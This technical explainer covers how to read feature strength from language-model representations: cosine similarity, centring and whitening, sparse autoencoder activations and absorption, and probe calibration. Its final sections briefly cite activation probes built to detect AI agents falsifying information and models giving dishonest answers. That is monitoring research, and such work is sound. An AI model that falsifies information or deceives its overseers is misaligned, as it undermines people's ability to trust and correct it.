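Cosine similarity ignores length and depends only on the angle, which changes with the point it is measured from. Suppose the average representation over many texts is (10, 0), the baseball direction is (0, 1), and a text about baseball has the representation (10, 2). The cosine between the text's representation and the baseball direction is only 0.20, because most of the representation's length comes from an offset that all texts share. Subtracting the average representation, which is called *centring*, leaves (0, 2) and raises the cosine to 1. Yao and colleagues point out that shifting every representation by the same amount changes the ordinary cosine but not the centred one.

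Centring can give even a tiny amount of a feature the maximum score. A text at (10, 0.02) contains a hundredth as much baseball, but after centring its cosine is also 1. For representations close to the average, the angle is mostly noise, so it helps to check the centred length before trusting a centred cosine. Centring also weakens the argument from RMSNorm, which divides by the length of the whole vector, including the offset. LayerNorm subtracts the average of each vector's own entries, not the average over texts.

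A few very large entries can cause a similar problem. Naihin and Stambler link the wide spread of lengths in the residual stream to such "rogue dimensions". For example, the vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.999, although they share only their first entry. Centring fixes this if the first entry is about 100 for every text. If the entry varies widely between texts, it will dominate the centred cosine as well.

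A set of vectors is *anisotropic* if most of them point in a few similar directions. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), this property determines whether the cosine is reliable for a given text encoder. A crude check for anisotropy is to compute the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of texts. If that average is 0.9, a cosine of 0.92 is very weak evidence that two texts are related.

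Cosines can also be biased for some inputs and not others. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared cosines from the language model BERT with human judgements. The cosines understated how similar frequent words were to other words and to other uses of the same word, even after accounting for words with several meanings. A single cutoff for "active" might therefore miss a feature more often in common words than in rare ones.

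### Whitening

A more thorough correction deals with every dimension at once. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, explains it geometrically. A large set of representations forms a cloud that is long in some directions and thin in others, like a stretched ellipsoid, and *whitening* reshapes the cloud into a sphere. The formula is

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − m)

where m is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Afterwards, every direction has the same variance and no two entries are correlated.

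For example, suppose the entries of x are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a centred representation is (10, 1). Its cosine with the feature direction (0, 1) is 0.10. Whitening divides the first entry by 10, giving (1, 1), and the cosine rises to 0.71. The cosine was low before whitening because the first entry varies on a larger scale, even though both entries are one standard deviation from their means.

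Whitening amounts to choosing a different *inner product*, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines both lengths and angles. The dot product of a whitened representation with a whitened feature direction is

d·Σ⁻¹(x − m)

The vector Σ⁻¹d is also the reading direction that Haufe and colleagues derived for cancelling correlated noise, so whitening both vectors before projecting has the same effect as using that direction. The various whitening formulas differ only by a rotation, which doesn't affect cosines.

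In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) trained SAEs in 40 configurations on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with and without whitening. For both types of SAE, whitening raised the accuracy of the best single latent from about 75.5% to 81%. It also lowered the explained variance, from 81% to 77% for one type and from 84% to 79% for the other. They suggest this is because whitening gives every direction equal importance, including those that contain only noise. The same applies to measuring a feature, since whitening greatly stretches any direction that hardly varies in the sample, along with any error in estimating its variance.

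### Whether training determines the angles

A deeper objection to cosines is that training may not determine them. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a simple recommender system, which learns a vector for each user and each item and uses their dot product to predict whether the user will choose the item. If two films have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), their cosine is 0.8. Dividing the first entry of every film's vector by 3 and multiplying the first entry of every user's vector by 3 leaves all the predictions the same, but the two films' vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.

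Under one common training objective, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. Steck and colleagues found one that makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Another common objective penalizes large user vectors and large item vectors separately. Its solutions differ only by rotation, so the cosines are unique, but nobody has shown that they are the best measure of similarity. As remedies, Steck and colleagues propose training on cosines from the start, standardizing the data before training, or mapping the vectors back into the space of the original data before comparing them.

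Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) view cosine similarity more favourably in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*. They use independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent axes, to re-express word vectors along axes that people can often interpret. The cosine of two words is then a sum with one term per axis, and each term shows how much meaning the words share along that axis. This helps explain what makes up a particular cosine, but it doesn't answer Steck and colleagues' objection, because rescaling the axes would change the terms.

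Steck and colleagues proved their result only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. Parts of a language model demonstrably have the same problem. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Stretching all of a model's word vectors (the weight vectors that score each possible next token) along one direction, and shrinking its final representations to match, changes none of its predictions. Training therefore doesn't determine the angles between word vectors.

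Yao and colleagues make the same point about attention, the sublayer that moves information between positions. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot products, so stretching the queries and shrinking the keys to match leaves the dot products unchanged but can change the cosines between keys. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding keys according to those cosines, so it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute exactly the same function.

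The ordinary cosine is less arbitrary for a residual-stream representation than for a query, a key or a word vector. Stretching the residual stream would change the length that RMSNorm divides by, and the model generally couldn't compensate for this. Rotations are still possible, but they preserve angles. None of this shows that perpendicular directions in the residual stream stand for unrelated features.

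Park and colleagues propose to choose an inner product by making it satisfy that last condition. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. A *causal inner product* is one that makes the directions of all causally separable concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that if you pick a random word from the vocabulary, learning its language tells you almost nothing about its gender. The assumption leads to the formula

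⟨u, v⟩ = u·C⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This is whitening again, but based on the vocabulary instead of on representations of texts. It has the attractive property that C⁻¹ turns the direction that reads a concept from the representation into the direction to add to the representation to change that concept. The formula isn't the only possibility. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them.

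Park and colleagues found evidence in experiments with LLaMA-2 that this inner product respects the meanings of concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that such evidence is weak because whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. They tested Gemma 2B using the setup of a later paper by Park's group, which applied the same whitening to hierarchies such as animals and mammals. Directions for joy and sadness came out roughly perpendicular, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Directions for made-up categories of random objects were also roughly perpendicular, and the pattern appeared even when they replaced the trained word vectors with random ones.

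The result for joy and sadness is defensible, since a text can be both joyful and sad. The result for random categories is harder to dismiss. Vectors in Gemma 2B have 2,048 entries, and random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. So finding that two concepts are nearly perpendicular after whitening is informative only if they are closer to perpendicular than random categories are. The same standard applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which used the causal inner product to study 28 pairs of languages in three models and found the languages largely separable.

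## Reading the activation from a sparse autoencoder

Projection and cosine similarity score one direction at a time, so other features can interfere with the score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) scores thousands of directions at once and reconstructs each representation from only a few of them. If the cricket latent accounts for an article on cricket, the baseball latent can stay at zero. A latent's activation therefore estimates the coefficient f in the additive model, with as much of the overlap from other features removed as possible. The quality of the estimate depends on the learned dictionary and the shortcut SAEs use to compute activations.

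### From representation to latent activation

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* turns the representation x into a list of latent activations f, and the *decoder* turns that list back into an approximation of x, written x̂. In the form that Bolik and colleagues use, the equations are

f = τ(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each row of W_e is one latent's encoder vector w, and each column of W_d is one latent's decoder vector d. The vector b_d is a constant that all representations share, b_e contains one offset per latent, and τ is a rule that sets most values to zero. For a single latent, the encoder works in four steps:

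1. Subtract b_d from the representation.
2. Take the dot product of the result with the latent's encoder vector w.
3. Add the latent's offset, which is usually negative.
4. Apply the rule τ, which either keeps the value or replaces it with zero.

For example, suppose x is (13, 4), b_d is (10, 0), w is (0.6, 0.8) and the offset is −1. Subtracting b_d leaves (3, 4), the dot product with w is 5, and adding the offset gives 4. If τ leaves this value unchanged, the latent's activation is 4, and the decoder adds 4 times d to the reconstruction.

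Some SAEs skip the subtraction, including the basic design described in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs. The two designs can compute the same activations, because subtracting b_d first only changes each latent's offset by a constant. But anyone who downloads an SAE has to know which form it uses, because using the wrong one shifts every value.

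The basic SAE learns all of these vectors by minimizing

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, is an *L1 penalty*, which penalizes large activations and pushes most of them to zero. Training uses no labels, so a researcher who wants to measure baseball first has to find a baseball latent. To find one, Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text, then choose the latent whose average differs most between texts with the feature and texts without it.

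Activations of different latents are comparable only if their decoder vectors have the same length, because doubling a decoder vector and halving its latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Most SAEs set this length to one. If an SAE doesn't, one can multiply each activation by the length of its latent's decoder vector to make the activations comparable.

### Selection rules

The rule τ determines what a zero means. In the earlier example with feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), only the third feature was active, and x was (3, 4). If an SAE's encoder vectors match those directions and b_d is zero, the three dot products are 3, 4 and 5. The four common rules then give different activations:

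| Rule | What it keeps | Activations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Every positive value | 3, 4, 5 with offsets of 0; 0, 0, 1 with offsets of −4 |
| JumpReLU | Every value above the latent's own threshold, unchanged | 0, 0, 5 with thresholds of 4.5 |
| TopK | The k largest values for this representation | 0, 0, 5 with k = 1 |
| BatchTopK | The k × B largest values across a batch of B representations | Anything from 0, 0, 0 to 3, 4, 5, depending on the batch |

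With ReLU, an offset negative enough to zero the two latents that respond only because of overlap also lowers the activation of the correct latent from 5 to 1. JumpReLU avoids this by using a threshold that determines whether a latent is active without changing its value.

Under TopK, a latent's activation depends on the values of the other latents. Suppose k is 2, and in one sentence the latents for baseball, Chicago and weather have values of 5, 4 and 3, so baseball and Chicago are active. In a second sentence, baseball still has a value of 5, but Chicago has 7 and weather has 6. The baseball activation drops from 5 to 0 although its own dot product is the same, so a zero from a TopK SAE shows only that at least k other latents scored higher. Conversely, in a sentence where no latent scores above 1, a baseball latent with a value of only 0.8 could be among the top two and count as active.

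BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between texts, which suits data where some texts contain more features than others. But a latent's activation then depends on which other texts are in the batch. This is usually fixed by estimating one threshold during training and applying it to every text afterwards, so that the finished SAE behaves like one with JumpReLU. For measurement, ReLU and JumpReLU have the advantage that a latent's activation depends only on x and that latent's own parameters.

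### Three numbers for one latent

A latent's encoder and decoder vectors generally differ, as filters and patterns do in brain recordings. Suppose the decoder vectors for baseball and cricket are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An encoder vector of (1, −0.75) for baseball has a dot product of 1 with the baseball decoder vector and 0 with the cricket one, so it measures baseball without interference from cricket. Its cosine similarity with the baseball decoder vector is 0.8.

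This creates three numbers that are easy to confuse. The *pre-activation* is the value before the selection rule, the activation is the value after it, and the projection is the dot product of x − b_d with the decoder vector. With ReLU and an offset of −0.5, the baseball latent gives these readings:

| | Baseball 2, cricket 5 | Baseball 0, cricket 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the decoder vector | 5 | 3 |
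| Pre-activation | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Activation | 1.5 | 0 |

Unlike the projection, the activation is correct when there is no baseball, and it is only slightly too low when there is some. The pre-activation is useful mainly when the activation is zero, because it shows whether the latent was just below its threshold or far below it. Large negative values are harder to interpret. In a ReLU SAE, −2 and −8 both become zero and have the same effect on the training loss, so training gives no direct reason for −8 to mean "less baseball" than −2.

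In real SAEs, a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ more than in this example. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the neurons of a one-layer language model. The median cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.5, with values clustered around 0.5 and 0.75. Random vectors of that dimension typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the two are clearly related, but projecting onto the decoder vector is a poor substitute for running the encoder.

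That median excludes the roughly 60% of latents that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder vector, though their decoder vectors pointed in many directions. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. Treating them as separate measurements would count one signal thousands of times. These results come from one small, early SAE, and later ones may differ.

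Some SAEs tie each feature's encoder vector to its decoder vector. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) compute each pre-activation by projecting onto the decoder vector, then rescaling and shifting the result. This saves parameters, but the encoder can't tilt its direction away from an overlapping feature, so it must rely on thresholds to remove interference.

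### Solving a search problem in one step

Even with a perfect dictionary, computing the right activations is difficult. They should reconstruct x accurately from very few latents, and finding them is a *sparse coding* problem. Algorithms such as ISTA solve this problem separately for each representation. They start with every activation at zero, adjust the activations to reduce the reconstruction error, push small values back to zero, and repeat until the values stop changing. An SAE encoder replaces this iteration with one matrix multiplication and one selection step. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the *amortisation gap*.

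O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this gap can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. This holds even when a slower method could recover the coefficients exactly. The gap arises because the encoder computes its scores from too few numbers. With 16 latents and an 8-dimensional representation, the 16 scores can't vary independently, and applying a threshold to each one separately can't recover the correct coefficients for every combination of features.

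The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is, so O'Neill and colleagues measured it on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. They scored each method by the correlation between its activations and the true coefficients. An encoder with an extra layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder when both were trained on the true coefficients. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest.

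Results on a real model were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, and an AI judge tried to describe each latent and predict where it would be active. Latents from an encoder with an extra layer had a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and sparse coding. Sparse coding should also have scored well if only accurate inference mattered, but the researchers suspect they trained it poorly. The judge also worked from each latent's strongest activations, so the test is weak evidence about whether moderate activations are accurate.

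The shortcut may introduce less error in an SAE that is already trained. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the trained encoder of an SAE with sparse connections against orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard sparse-coding method. The sets of latents they chose overlapped by about 82%. Recalculating the activations of the chosen latents to fit x as closely as possible reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024 and made the process 2.6 times slower. The improvement in reconstruction is fairly small, but the disagreement over almost a fifth of the latents matters for determining whether a particular latent is active.

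Later work suggests that the dictionary is a bigger problem than the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested SAEs on new combinations of familiar synthetic features. A solver that optimized the activations separately for each input recovered the features almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but not with the SAE's own dictionary, because many of the SAE's decoder vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a slower solver of this kind is therefore worth trying only if there is reason to trust the decoder vectors.

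Barin-Pacela and colleagues also give a reason to keep working on sparse inference despite these failures. Suppose a network has a million features, with 100 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the coefficients, while a linear method needs about 20,000. Representations in many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for a good nonlinear method but too few for a linear method to read every feature accurately.

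### Activations that are too small

The L1 penalty makes activations systematically too low, an effect called *shrinkage*. Suppose one latent explains x by itself, its decoder vector has length one, and its true coefficient is c. An activation of f leaves a squared error of (c − f)² and adds a penalty of λf. The total is smallest when

f = c − λ/2

or when f is zero, if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a coefficient of 10 gives an activation of 9.5, a coefficient of 1 gives 0.5, and a coefficient of 0.4 gives zero. The order is mostly right, but the ratios are wrong. A feature that is 10 times as strong as another looks 19 times as strong, and weak features disappear.

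There are several remedies:

- *Gated SAEs* use one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to decide how strongly. The penalty applies only to the first calculation, so it puts no downward pressure on the strength.
- JumpReLU SAEs can penalize the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations, so a latent pays the same price whether its activation is 1 or 10.
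- TopK and BatchTopK SAEs need no penalty, because the selection rule already limits the number of active latents.
- For an existing SAE, a researcher can keep the encoder's choice of active latents and recalculate their activations by least squares, as in the matching-pursuit comparison above.

All of these correct the size of an activation, and none of them guarantees that the right latents are active.

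Wieciech and colleagues extended the gated design to allow negative activations. Ordinary SAEs need two latents to represent opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", while one signed latent could represent both. Their half-size SAEs reconstructed representations about as well as full-size gated ones. But in a blinded check, people could rarely identify opposite meanings for a latent's positive and negative sides. A negative activation in such an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the feature's opposite is present.

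### Absorption

A more serious error occurs when a latent's activation is zero although its feature is clearly present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a case of this in Gemma 2 2B, reported in *A is for Absorption*. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its decoder vector included some of the "starts with S" direction. In this failure, called *absorption*, a more specific latent represents the general feature on some inputs, and the general latent is inactive on them.

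The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", with the two perpendicular and of length one. Every "short" token contains both features, so its representation is s + t, while other words starting with S have the representation s. Now let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, and give the two latents these vectors:

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Activation on s | Activation on s + t |
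|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | s − δt | s | 1 | 1 − δ |
| "Short" | t | t + δs | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction of "short" is (1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t, which is exact for every δ. But the activations sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption, when δ = 1 and the general latent is inactive on "short". The decoder vector for "short" is then longer than one. If training fixes its length at one, the activation must rise to 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

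Absorption also makes a latent's encoder and decoder vectors diverge. At δ = 1, the cosine similarity between them is 0.71 for both latents. A low similarity can therefore be a sign of either absorption or useful interference removal.

A specific feature can also partly suppress the latent for a more general one. In a toy model where the strength of the general feature varied, the general latent activated at 1.00 when its feature appeared alone at full strength, but only at 0.22 when the specific feature was present too. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the activation fell to zero. So comparing activations between texts can be misleading even when both are above zero.

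In Gemma 2 2B, the decoder vector of the "short" latent was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's was, but the "short" latent's activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing its contribution reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other latent's did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its decoder vector, which is good evidence that the model used this part. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and it was more common in wide SAEs and in those with few active latents.

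One way to allow for absorption is to add up what every active latent contributes along the feature direction p:

f₁(d₁·p) + f₂(d₂·p) + f₃(d₃·p) + …

For "short", this total would include the share that the specific latent took over. But it equals the projection onto p of the SAE's reconstruction minus b_d, so it brings back the interference that the SAE was supposed to remove.

### Two absorption metrics that disagree

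Chanin and colleagues measure absorption by its causal effect. They first find the main latents for a letter, then look for tokens where all of those latents are inactive but a trained classifier correctly detects the letter. For each such token, they estimate how much removing each latent would affect the model's spelling. They count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the classifier's direction, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the second largest. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the classifier gets right.

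This metric is deliberately conservative, so it misses cases where several latents share the role and cases where the main latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to a later token position, so editing the original token has little effect.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the causal test with projections so that the metric would work at every layer. They compute how much the main latents and the other latents each contribute along the classifier's direction. If the main latents contribute less than the representation itself contains, the score is

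absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

For example, if the main latents contribute 6 and the others contribute 3, the score is 0.33. The score captures partial absorption, in which a general latent is still active but more weakly (*Feature Hedging*, 2025), and it allows any number of latents to represent the feature together. But with the published settings, any active latent that overlaps positively with the classifier's direction can count, so some of the score may come from ordinary interference.

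In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák compared the projection and causal metrics on a new feature, whether a word begins with a capital letter. The projection metric detected absorption on 12% of the 130 tokens tested, against 3% for random directions. The causal metric detected none among 727 candidate tokens for Gemma 2 2B and 273 for the 9B model. This result is hard to attribute to an incapable model or a broken metric, because the 9B model did the capitalization task with 91% accuracy and the causal metric detected absorption for spelling at the same layer.

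This is one author's blog experiment, and only one feature had enough data to be informative. The comparison is also flawed. Dvořák calls the projection metric the current SAEBench standard, but the post's version requires a single latent to dominate the others by a factor of three. SAEBench has no such requirement and reports a fraction summed over latents. Requiring a single dominant latent is closer to Chanin and colleagues' causal metric. They chose that metric's numerical cutoffs by inspecting spelling data, so the cutoffs may not suit capitalization.

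The experiment makes it plausible that a latent can supply much of a feature's projection without the model relying on that latent, but it doesn't show that the SAEBench score is too high. Dvořák attributes the result to the SAE spreading capitalization over several latents, in which case removing any one of them would have little effect.

### Sensitivity and unstable sets of latents

Absorption is only one cause of false zeros. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often false zeros occur from any cause. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the latent and asked for 10 similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a bad description can't lower the score.

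One test used an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. It measured how often each latent was active on new passages meant to resemble ones that had activated it. Most latents scored well, but of 1,347 that an AI judge had found easy to interpret, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were really similar, people rated 62 that had failed to activate their latent. They judged 79% to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the latent. Most of the failures were therefore due to the latents rather than to dissimilar passages.

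Sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the larger ones missed about one similar passage in seven. More specific latents may be easier to name, but they activate less reliably on their subject. The true miss rate could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs for being too rare or for often being inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. The study also counted only whether a latent was active, so it didn't test whether the activation strength was right.

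The same problem appears in vision models. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show maps in which a latent for an object is inactive in parts of that object. They attribute this partly to SAEs treating each image patch separately. Their alternative encourages neighbouring patches to share latents, and it recovered known features better in 288 of 300 synthetic tests.

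When Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns (as in "yellow shovel"), the adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the latents that had been active on the plain noun. The share rose with each adjective. TopK SAEs must lose some latents because each new one displaces an old one, but SAEs without a fixed limit lost them too. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed the same pattern.

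Some of these zeros may be correct. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have used the information and stopped storing it at the noun. Of those, around 80% had pre-activations close to zero on the noun and few were strongly negative, so most were not being actively suppressed. Recording the pre-activations for both prompts would show whether a lost latent dropped sharply or only fell slightly below its threshold.

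## Training a probe and reading its output

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a feature the researcher has already chosen, so the researcher doesn't have to search for a matching latent, as with an SAE. To train a probe for baseball, the researcher labels some texts as being about baseball or not, then trains the classifier to predict the label from each text's representation. For any new text, the probe outputs a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be about baseball, which is not the same as how much of the baseball feature its representation contains.

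### Fitting and testing

Most probes are *logistic regressions*:

p = sigmoid(w·x + c), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe computes a *logit*, z = w·x + c, where w is the weight vector and c is a constant. The vector w is a reading direction, so it generally differs from the feature direction. The sigmoid converts the logit into a probability p, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and c to minimize the sum of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones, plus λ‖w‖². The log terms are large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label, and λ‖w‖² is a *regularization* penalty that discourages large weights.

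In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to detect whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They paired each of 500 exam questions with its correct answer and a wrong one, asked four open models whether each answer was correct, and recorded each model's representation at the last token of the prompt. They fitted the probes, which were logistic regressions, on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. They kept both answers to a question together in the training or test set, so the probes were tested only on new questions.

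They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher output than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The four probes averaged 0.775, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.488. The 0.775 is probably a little too high, because they picked each model's best layer using the same questions they used to test the probes.

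Held-out questions come from the same source as the training questions, so a probe also needs a test on data that differ in a known way. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote the test questions as patients' questions, clinical notes and slang-filled messages, AUROC fell by 0.095 on average. It fell by only 0.031 on medical specialties absent from training. On two other sets of exam questions it fell by 0.12 and 0.21, and on the second set the probes were close to guessing. Reformatting the second set's questions to match the training set didn't help, so the researchers suspect that the way its wrong answers were written caused the drop.

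Probes trained on short prompts can also do poorly on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this with probes for cyberattack requests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Averaging over tokens dilutes the signal, so one of their new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead.

### Confidence is not an amount

Suppose that projections onto the baseball direction average 0 for ordinary texts and 6 for baseball texts, and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ. If the two groups are equally common, the correct probability for a text with projection s is

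p = sigmoid(6(s − 3)/σ²)

With σ = 1, the probe outputs 0.998 for a projection of 4 and almost 1 for a projection of 8, although the second text has twice as much baseball by this measure. With σ = 3, it outputs only 0.66 for a projection of 4. The output depends on both how strongly the feature is present and how well it separates the two groups. Using the logit instead of p avoids the flattening near 1, but the logit still depends on σ.

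Even an accurate probe can fail to measure how strongly a feature is active. In a synthetic test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, a linear probe kept an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations of features, but its score for recovering the features fell to 0.07 out of 1.

The output also depends on how common the feature was in training. Take a well-calibrated probe trained on half baseball texts and half others, and a text for which it outputs 0.90. Among training texts with that output, there were nine baseball texts for every other text. Now suppose that only one text in a hundred is about baseball. Other texts are 99 times as common as baseball texts, so the ratio becomes 9 to 99, and the correct output is 9/108, or about 0.08. In general,

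new odds = old odds × (odds of the feature in the new data / odds of the feature in training)

where the odds are p / (1 − p). For a logistic probe, this amounts to adding a constant to c, here log(1/99) = −4.6. The correction assumes that baseball texts still resemble the baseball texts from training, and likewise for the others, so that only the proportions have changed.

Weighting examples during training has the same effect as changing the proportions of the classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained some probes on a few spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones, but weighted the logistic probes' training so that both classes counted equally. An output of 0.90 from one of those logistic probes should therefore be read as a probability for a set of emails that is half spam.

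### Regularization and calibration

A probe is *calibrated* if, among texts with an output of 0.9, about 90% have the feature. Regularization can worsen calibration. When a representation has thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred examples, some w nearly always separates the training examples perfectly. Doubling w and c then lowers the training loss, so without a penalty the weights would keep growing and every output would approach 0 or 1. The penalty λ stops this growth, so its strength affects whether a text has a logit of 1, 2 or 4, and thus an output of 0.73, 0.88 or 0.98. The penalty also changes the direction of w somewhat. With balanced classes and a very strong penalty, w points along the difference in means.

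Mishra and colleagues had fewer training examples than dimensions, and their probes were badly calibrated. The *expected calibration error*, which sorts outputs into ten bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean output and its actual share of positives, was 0.341. A value below 0.05 usually counts as good. *Platt scaling*, which fits a second logistic curve to the outputs on separate examples, reduced the error to 0.135. A more flexible correction reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the roughly 100 examples available. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also reserves part of its data for turning probe scores into probabilities.

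A simpler fix, *temperature scaling*, divides every logit by one number T. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) used a T of about 3.27 on a classifier that decides when an AI assistant should offer help. Dividing by this T turns an output of 0.96 into 0.73. Temperature scaling never moves an output across 0.5, so it can't replace the base-rate correction, which adds a constant to the logit.

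Some probes are well calibrated with little adjustment. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.010 or less on four kinds of text. Other probes err consistently in one direction. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probes mostly underestimated the stakes, as judged by GPT-4o. More training data doesn't always improve calibration. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models for pathology images, found that additional labels improved calibration on new data when the probe still ranked those data well, but tended to worsen it when the ranking had failed.

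### Rankings and cutoffs

AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, leaves it unchanged. Base-rate corrections, temperature scaling and the rescaling caused by regularization therefore don't affect AUROC, but each can change which texts exceed a fixed cutoff.

Cutoffs also fail when the texts change. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a cutoff that gave a false-alarm rate of 5% on one set of harmless prompts gave 27–31% on another. Resetting the cutoff on prompts from the second set brought the rate back to about 5%. For one of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on writing style.

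Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, using a difference-in-means projection that detects rule violations and harmful content. Leaving a dataset out of the calibration examples lowered the average AUROC on it from 0.849 to 0.728, which still gave a useful ranking. However, a cutoff carried over from other datasets and meant to catch 95% of violations was not useful, because it gave false-alarm rates of 77–94%.

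A probe's ranking can also get much worse when the negative examples are harder to distinguish from the positive ones. Probes for harmful requests in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.996–0.999 on a broad test, but 0.701–0.860 on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Similarly, a high AUROC for separating baseball text from random web pages is weak evidence that a probe can separate baseball from cricket.

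A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the cutoffs people need. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting AI agents falsifying information. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate.

### Which kind of probe to use

Tyagi and Heimersheim compared 13 probes in a setting with very few positive examples, as might happen with rare misbehaviour by an AI system. Some were logistic regressions on the representation or on 1,024 SAE latents. One was an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token. The cosine probes computed

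cos(x, m₊) − cos(x, m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average representations of positive and negative examples. The study describes mean-difference probes but didn't test them. The tasks were to detect spam from the representations of Gemma 2 9B, and dishonest answers from those of Llama 3.3 70B.

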